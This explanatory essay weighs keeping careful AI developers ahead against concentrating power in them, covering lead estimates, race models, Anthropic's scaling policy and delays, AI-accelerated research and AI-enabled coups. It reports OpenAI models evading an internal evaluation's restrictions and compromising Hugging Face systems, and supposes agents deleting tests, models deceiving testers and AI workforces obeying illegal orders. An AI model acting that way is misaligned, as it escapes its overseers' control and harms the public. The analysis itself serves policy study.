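# Keeping careful AI developers ahead without concentrating power in them

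## What the tension is and what it assumes

One strategy for avoiding a disaster with very capable AI is to keep the most careful developers ahead. Supporters argue that such a system can be made safe, but only with skill, money and time that few companies have, so the world is better off if those few build it first. Critics answer that advanced AI would also be a source of economic, political and military power, and that protecting the leaders could leave a handful of people holding that power with nobody able to check them. Both sides may be right, and many of the measures that hold back careless developers also concentrate power in the ones that remain.

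*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. If an engineer asks a coding agent to get a faulty program through its tests, an aligned agent fixes the program, whereas a misaligned one might delete the tests if no one is checking. The intentions an aligned system follows need not be good. A well-aligned system controlled by a would-be dictator does what that person wants, so solving alignment does not by itself prevent AI from concentrating power.

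A *frontier developer* is a company or state project building AI at or near the highest existing level of capability. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. A *careful developer* is a frontier developer that is both able to align its systems and willing to accept delay or cost to do so. An example would be a company that finds in testing that a finished model lies, and holds it back for four months to fix the problem while customers leave for a competitor. Whether any real firm meets this definition is disputed. A *laggard* is a developer behind the leaders that lacks the skill, money or will to align what it builds, such as a start-up that copies published methods on rented chips and employs nobody to test how the result behaves. A developer in second place is not necessarily a laggard.

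A *lead* is the time the next developer needs to reach the leader's current capability. If one company reaches a capability in January and its nearest rival reaches it in May, the lead was four months. *Power concentration* means that a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check or take back. An example would be a company whose systems ran a country's payments and air defence, so that the government could not enforce a court order against it without switching both off.

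### The conflict in four premises

1. A developer that builds advanced AI carelessly could cause a catastrophe, including for people who had no part in building it.
2. Aligning advanced AI is possible, but only a few developers have what it takes.
3. So those few should stay ahead of everyone else, or develop advanced AI alone.
4. Whoever alone holds advanced AI may be able to escape every outside check.

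The conflict arises only if alignment is difficult but possible. If any competent team could align AI easily, nobody would need to hold laggards back. If no team could, a careful developer's lead would help very little, and the sensible policy would be for everyone to stop. Anthropic's chief executive takes a position between these in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has an obvious interest in this view, though it may still be correct.

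Premise 3 also follows less directly than it seems to. A laggard seven months behind a careful developer will still build its own system, so getting there first averts a catastrophe only if the careful developer can use its lead to make that later system less dangerous. The policy also works only if somebody can tell which developers are careful. Furthermore, staying ahead doesn't require developing alone. When a company is three months ahead of two competent rivals, customers, employees and governments can turn to those rivals. A company that develops alone doesn't face that pressure, so the danger in premise 4 grows as a company moves from being ahead to being alone.

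### Outrunning, restricting and merging

People who want careful developers to stay ahead can have quite different policies in mind.

A developer *outruns* its rivals when it improves faster than they do, with more computing power, better researchers or better-kept secrets. Much of this depends on money. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Outrunning rivals doesn't restrict what they may do. It gives private power to the company's managers and funders, and that power lasts only as long as they stay ahead. But the need to stay ahead is also a reason to cut corners. Amodei concedes a version of this problem. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' safety practices, but that being ahead also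 accelerates the field. He denies that his strategy amounts to rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

*Restricting* rivals means slowing them down. The tools include licences for training large models, controls on chips, and limits on open weights. (Weights are a trained model's numerical parameters. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.) The United States tightened its chip controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule imposes licensing requirements aimed at Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centres. People familiar with two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, said that Zhipu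 might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Leading companies also restrict rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic try to block distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. Moonshot has rejected suggestions that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

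Restricting competitors, unlike outrunning them, gives someone the power to decide who may compete. Governments hold most of that power, and the firms they protect have a strong incentive to influence how they use it. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, warned against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel", although he also thinks that many of their fears are genuine. Restrictions can also fail to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A chip rule affects developers according to their nationality and how much computing power they want, so ByteDance gets no credit for recently setting up an alignment team.

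*Merging* rivals means pooling their researchers, chips and models in one project, under a company, a state or a group of states. The attraction for safety is that the members stop racing each other, but they also lose an outside check on their work. When a laboratory misjudges its own model today, researchers at a competitor know enough to notice and have a motive to speak up. In a single project, those researchers would work for the same employer as the people who built the model. Power would lie with whoever can appoint and dismiss the project's head. States could write stronger oversight into the founding terms than any private company now faces, but that oversight would have to work without the added check of competition.

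At the end of 2026, the United States is trying both to outrun rival AI developers and to restrict them. US companies race one another, while the US government holds back their Chinese rivals. Nobody has merged the leading laboratories.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

The leading American AI laboratory is only slightly ahead of its rivals. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, scores models on an Intelligence Index that covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 17 November 2026). Google's best model had been eight points behind the leader three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis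 launched the current version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so one release can change the ranking.

Points on that index do not convert into months, but the research institute Epoch AI has counted how long each model led the institute's own Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may have a stronger model in-house, so the most important lead could be hidden from outsiders.

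Developers further back are harder to place because estimates of their position use different measures. Epoch AI measures how many months ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and its *Open-weight models* collects its findings on models with public weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses months, but for hacking skills, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses them for Chinese laboratories in general. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares points on the Artificial Analysis index. Bloomberg Intelligence, whose estimate appears in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), uses percentages on a single benchmark, LiveBench.

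| Comparison | Gap | Yardstick | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models | 7 months on average; lowest 4, highest 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US models | 6–7 months | General estimate | December 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese behind US models | 47 points against 65 | Intelligence Index | 27 November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese behind US models | 3% | LiveBench | 5 October 2026 | The Business Times |
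| Open-weight behind closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | 4–7 months | AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | 6–7 months | Epoch's hacking index | 16 October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | 32 points against 58 | Intelligence Index | 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

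The Chinese rows and the open-weight rows are not independent evidence, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The 3% figure is an outlier. It comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Several models score above 80 on that test, so it may have little room left to distinguish them. Later in October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the top model and the best open-weight contender then grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests are harder, and developers may also have fitted their models to the public ones. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of that contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro; the 32 in the table is for models that people could download. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks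 underestimate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two.

Gaps measured in months also need careful interpretation, because they can differ from gaps measured in points. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag it finds for open-weight models with 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier climbs by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. A sudden jump in the top score widens the gap in points at once but leaves the gap in months unchanged.

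A fair estimate is that Chinese laboratories are about half a year behind American ones, give or take a few months. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence described a record low in October, while Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag could grow to nine months as curbs on chips and distillation take effect. Inc. Russia reports that the US standards institute NIST had already put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. ChinaTalk adds a figure that matters more for policy than any of these. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely, by distillation, by reusing proven methods and by other means. Being able to follow American work therefore removes roughly half the lead that American laboratories would otherwise have.

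### What the figures support

There is some evidence that careless development is dangerous, though it concerns smaller harms. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So a model half a year behind the frontier can do damage, and its makers cannot supervise everyone who downloads it. But this is misuse of a tool, which is very different from an unaligned system causing a catastrophe, so Premise 1 is still a forecast.

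The figures show that few developers can *build* at the frontier. Every model at the front of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts just three American champions. Capability scores are no evidence for the separate claim that few can *align* what they build. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* offers some support for that claim, since it concludes that the followers have caught up on capability but not on safety. But the leaders' own record makes it hard to simply rank them higher on safety. In July OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Skill at building and skill at aligning may well go together, because both take money and good researchers,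 but this is an assumption.

An American laboratory that relies on speed can expect to lead its American rivals for weeks or a few months, so a policy of keeping a careful developer ahead needs either several of the leading laboratories to be careful or something more than speed. American laboratories have a longer lead over Chinese and open-weight developers, but there are more of those developers. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, and a restriction that stops most of them may still fail to stop the most important one.

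Judging by public models, no company has the most capable AI to itself at the end of 2026. Three companies are within five points of each other, and each limits what the others can get away with. Premise 4 is therefore conditional, and these numbers can't be used to test it. How much it matters depends on whether a lead of months could grow into one that no rival can close, for instance because AI systems start doing most of the work of building their successors. Epoch's frontier, which has risen in a straight line since September 2024, tracks only whichever company is in front, so it can't be used to predict how far the next one might fall behind.

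## What a careful developer's lead is good for

A developer can use its lead to work on safety before its nearest rival reaches the same capability. Suppose a careful developer is five months ahead and finds that its newest model deceives the people who test it. The developer can stop for three months to find out why and still be two months ahead when it starts again. A developer with a two-week lead would fall behind if it stopped for that long, and if the company that overtook it were careless, the pause might have made everyone less safe.

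### What a developer can do with the time

Waiting makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time, most obviously for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a simple picture from Carlsmith in which every developer has a *safety range*, the highest capability it could build or deploy safely, and a *capability frontier*, the highest it has reached so far. The developer deploys AI safely only if its range stays above its frontier. Safety research raises the range and ordinary research raises the frontier, so a developer with a lead can stop raising its frontier while the range catches up.

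Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers. In its baseline, each extra month of research cuts the danger still ahead by about 8%, so six weeks would cut it by about 11% and six months by about 40%. Waiting also adds some risk, because the developer spends those months running a model that is already somewhat dangerous. Gan fitted the numbers to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. They are not estimates of the real risk, and if safety research proved unproductive, the extra months would reduce the danger very little. Extra effort is a poor substitute for time in this model, because a developer that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted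 to safety learns only one and a half times as fast.

A leading developer can also warn others, because it is the first to see how a more capable model misbehaves. If it publishes what it finds, rivals and governments have time to react before the lead runs out. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) puts concrete evidence of risk first among what a responsible developer could produce, because it increases the political will to deal with the problem.

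A careful developer can also use its lead to strengthen defences. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The clearest case is hacking, where open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's tests. If the leader uses its own model to find security holes, software makers have roughly that long to fix them before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The fixes also have to reach users in time, which had not happened when GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits.

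Finally, a lead gives a developer something to bargain with. A company in front can offer to slow down if its rivals do too, and they have reason to accept. Amodei also describes a more informal kind of influence, in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, objects that a company in second place can also set an example (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the example then has less force. A formal bargain is harder to strike because rivals may not believe that the leader is ahead. One reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that laboratories need a way to prove a lead without leaking information that would let others catch up.

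### How fast a lead runs out

Subtracting the pause from the lead, as in the five-month example, assumes that rivals keep up their pace while the leader waits. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American companies would have less for Chinese companies to steal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the group's estimate that if the leader stopped, its rival would take roughly twelve months to catch up, which is about twice the current Chinese lag. OpenAI and Google presumably depend much less on copying Anthropic, so each month Anthropic paused would use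 up about a month of its lead over them.

Whether a developer should pause also depends on who would take over. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), LessWrong user RogerDearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But a short pause that raised the company's own chance of success to 85% would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing first place was below 20%.

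### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much a lead increases safety when every team wants to win. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

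Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The range µ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is close to 0, teams are about equally capable, and the way to win is to skimp on safety.

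Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The second team could match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and winning at that level would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by competing, and 0.6 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without changing that. At that level, the chance of disaster is 40%.

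In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stays at 0.5 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1 to give the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

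| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes every case in the table more dangerous. More teams usually do too, because they narrow the average gap between first and second place. The exception is when µ is higher and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that can't tell that it is behind, or that a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. But secrecy is not clearly good policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder trust, and Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities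 make it harder for two firms to keep holding back.

In the race model, all teams are equally conscientious, and the leader takes more precautions only because its lead allows it to. The model's case for a lead therefore doesn't depend on being able to identify a careful developer. But it does assume that the leader always converts its whole advantage into safety, and that the race ends with the first AI, so a careless team that finishes a week later does no harm. Both assumptions are disputed. The model also doesn't measure capability in units of time, so nobody can use it to turn a three-month lead into a probability.

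Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other for at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This fits the idea that a lead makes people more careful, but it is weak evidence. The researchers had set out to test other hypotheses, which failed, and they looked for this pattern afterwards. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no less likely to repeat it when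 they were ahead. Eventual winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, so being ahead was partly a sign of having taken risks.

### What Anthropic has done with its lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't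 adhere to similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

The new clause follows from the case for keeping careful developers ahead, because a careful developer shouldn't pause if that would only put a less careful one in first place. But in the race model, the winner takes the fewest precautions when the race is close, so the clause frees Anthropic from its promise when a pause would be most valuable. Much also depends on what counts as a significant lead. American laboratories' leads over one another are now so short that a company that wanted to keep going could reasonably call them insignificant.

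Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay in November. Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the lead Anthropic could have over its American rivals. It is between a tenth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

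However, a developer that puts off one training run by six weeks doesn't necessarily lose six weeks of lead. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling shows dangerous capabilities arriving a median of only two to three days later, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since the next model may come out weeks late while the later and more dangerous ones, which depend on research that never stopped, slip by only days. In that case Anthropic has gained six weeks for security and alignment work while giving up little of its lead, which is good for the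 safety of that one model. But the delay would do little to give the rest of the world more time.

Anthropic has a less publicised rule that may matter more. It will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland calculates that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

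Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. But the post reports that in its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something. The post also mentions a bigger sacrifice. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. That was a delay in release, and a company can keep using a finished model internally, so holding back a release costs revenue without necessarily slowing the company's research.

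### Whether leaders slow down

These cases show that a leading company will give up some of its lead for safety, but not that it will give up most of it or use the time where it is needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns at AI companies were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could verify, with the extra time spent on serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Since then, Anthropic has said that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The reassignment is more persuasive than the delay itself, because it changes what people work on.

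Anthropic's progress is also speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now brings as much progress as three months did then. A lead of the same length therefore covers more new capability, and safety researchers have less time with each new level of it.

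A bigger problem is that a developer has to gain its lead before it can use it. If a company hurries to gain three months and then pauses for three months, it reaches the dangerous capability on the day it would have reached it anyway. It can do three months of its work with a stronger model to study, which may be worth something, but it hasn't added any time. Its hurry has probably made its rivals hurry too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when developers race, safety researchers have less time at every level of capability and should therefore expect to make less progress at each.

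Gan's model also suggests that the hope of getting ahead drives much of the race. In the model, laboratories slow down a great deal when they aren't competing for first place. If each publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would choose jointly. (In practice, those findings would also reach foreign rivals.) So a careful developer's existing lead is worth keeping, but that isn't a good argument for entering the race to get one.

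### Whether a few months are enough

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China. The models support Lifland's view, if one accepts their inputs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to bring it under a proposed limit. At Gan's rate of 8% a month, the danger halves every eight months, so the nearly six halvings needed would take nearly four years, including the research that would have happened anyway. Gan's own comparison gives a similar result. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that suited all three, they would take 69 months. The extra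 51 months is longer than any company's lead, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

America's lead over China is longer by some estimates, but even a year would be a small part of what Lifland has in mind. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

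Shlegeris worries instead that there may be no careful leader. He argues that too much safety planning concentrates on optimistic scenarios in which a responsible developer has a substantial lead. He also considers scenarios in which the clear leader is irresponsible, or in which several companies are level and some of them are irresponsible. He imagines ten people inside an irresponsible company who take the danger seriously, with perhaps 3% of its computing power and no authority to slow anyone else down. Some readers thought 3% was too high. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, published four plans for misalignment risk, A to D, which cover more than the case of a careful leader with time to spare.

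Supporters of a lead can answer that a few months can be useful without solving alignment. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so a developer could save its lead until shortly before then and still apply it to most of the danger, though recognising the moment would be hard. A short lead is also long enough to patch software or publish a warning, and it may be long enough to negotiate. On Lifland's view, a lead too short for the alignment research is best used to get more time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to agree on an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China.

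### Laggards still arrive

Other developers keep building after the first AI is finished, though the race model assumes the race ends there. If a careful developer spends a six-month lead on making its own system safe, the likely result is a safe system now and an unsafe one from somebody else six months later, so the lead only delays the danger.

Supporters reply that the leader's research would by then be available to everyone. But a laggard may be unable to afford a method that needs a large budget or a specialist team, or may not care to use it. Shlegeris considers the reverse case, in which responsible companies trail an irresponsible leader. He thinks they should concentrate on research the leader could import, and that safety measures at a careless company must be cheap and not get in the way of anyone's work. A careful leader that wants to help laggards would need to develop such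 methods deliberately, and the ones it most needs for its own models may be quite different. Defences are more dependable in one respect, because a software patch works whether or not the laggard cooperates. A patch can stop a known kind of hacking, but it is much less clear what would stop a misaligned system with broad abilities.

The other reply is that laggards arrive later if the leader slows down, because they then have less to copy. This is a good reason for the whole American frontier to slow down together, but a weaker one for a single company to do so, since a Chinese laboratory with no new Claude to learn from can learn from OpenAI's models. Gan reaches a similar result for rivals at the frontier. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if the same rule bound them all.

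A careful developer could permanently stop laggards from catching up only by using its lead to prevent anyone else from building advanced AI, either by persuading governments to forbid it or by using its own systems to enforce a ban. That would require the kind of power that critics of the strategy fear.

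## How a lead turns into unaccountable power

A company with the best AI model does not automatically have power over anyone, because its customers can leave, its staff can resign, and courts can enforce the law against it. Critics of keeping careful developers ahead argue that a long enough lead would weaken all of these checks, first in the market, then in research and finally in politics.

### Market power

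Developing a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more customer's question costs little. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on equally good models, and each has 100 million customers. Each must recover $100 per customer before it makes a profit. A single company serving all 200 million would have to recover only $50 from each. It could undercut any newcomer, which would have to spend $10 billion before winning its first customer.

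A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, such as a town's piped water supply. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards concentration for this reason. They also noted that one general model can serve lawyers, programmers and hospitals, so its owner can spread the cost over many markets.

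Critics reply that a frontier model lasts for months, not decades like a water pipe. The leader therefore has to pay the fixed cost again for each generation, and a rival can win the next round. Customers can switch models much more easily than a town can switch pipes, and investors can keep a rival in the race before it has many customers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue.

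The evidence so far favours the critics. The leading American companies remain close together, and prices have fallen. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text). By November its successor cost $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Cheaper computing may explain some of that drop, but a company without serious rivals would have had less reason to pass the saving on.

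However, the market is competitive partly because followers can copy the leaders, buy chips and publish their weights. A government that blocked distillation, rationed chips and licensed large training runs for the sake of safety would raise the cost of catching up, and could create the monopoly that the critics say doesn't exist. Competition law can deal with high prices, but it helps less once a government depends on the monopolist's systems to do its own work.

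### AI that does AI research

A company can lose its market lead when a rival releases a better product, but its research lead could grow without limit if its AI systems did the research. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and building more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback is. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The researchers call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress would keep speeding up even when the developer added no more staff or chips. In their model, that happens when three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

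1. How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. Cunningham and colleagues put this at 1, because they estimate that both have been tripling every year.
2. How much research effort rises, in effect, when AI becomes more capable. This is the most uncertain of the three.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

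For each round of improvement to be bigger than the last, the second number therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. At 9%, a 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further improvement of about 6%, then one of about 3.4%, and the effect would die away.

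The 9% is a rough calculation from what engineers say about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They also list things that could slow the loop, such as shortages of data, chips for experiments, or researchers with good judgement. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for such limits is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

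Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But it also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and that including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4.

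A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, since progress might slow again if Anthropic stopped adding chips and people. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating. If they are right, some other part of the work has barely sped up, because the company as a whole is improving its models only about twice as fast.

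Even if every developer benefits equally from such a loop, the leader's advantage in capability can grow. If a rival stays exactly three months behind, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable than the rival's when capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. This gap would give the leader power only if the progress carried over to fields such as hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work.

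Outsiders would struggle to see this happening. The models behind Anthropic's recent gains are unreleased, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing would have given others a roadmap for going faster. This is a good reason for secrecy if the goal is to keep other developers behind. But it also means that the more a leader learns about accelerating its research, the less it can tell the public, so a lead can weaken accountability even when nobody intends to abuse it.

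### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can only be as cruel as the people who serve them are willing to be, and that AI could remove this limit.

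Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of one AI model do the same work, they are likely to make the same decision, so the plotters only need to get one model to obey.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of where this could lead. An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure of power in which AI systems do the work that once needed the cooperation of many people. The paper argues that one could happen even in an established democracy, and describes three things that would make it more likely.

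**Loyal AI workforces.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader even when the orders are illegal. For example, a president about to lose an impeachment vote might order police robots to keep members of parliament out of the building, an order that human officers might refuse.

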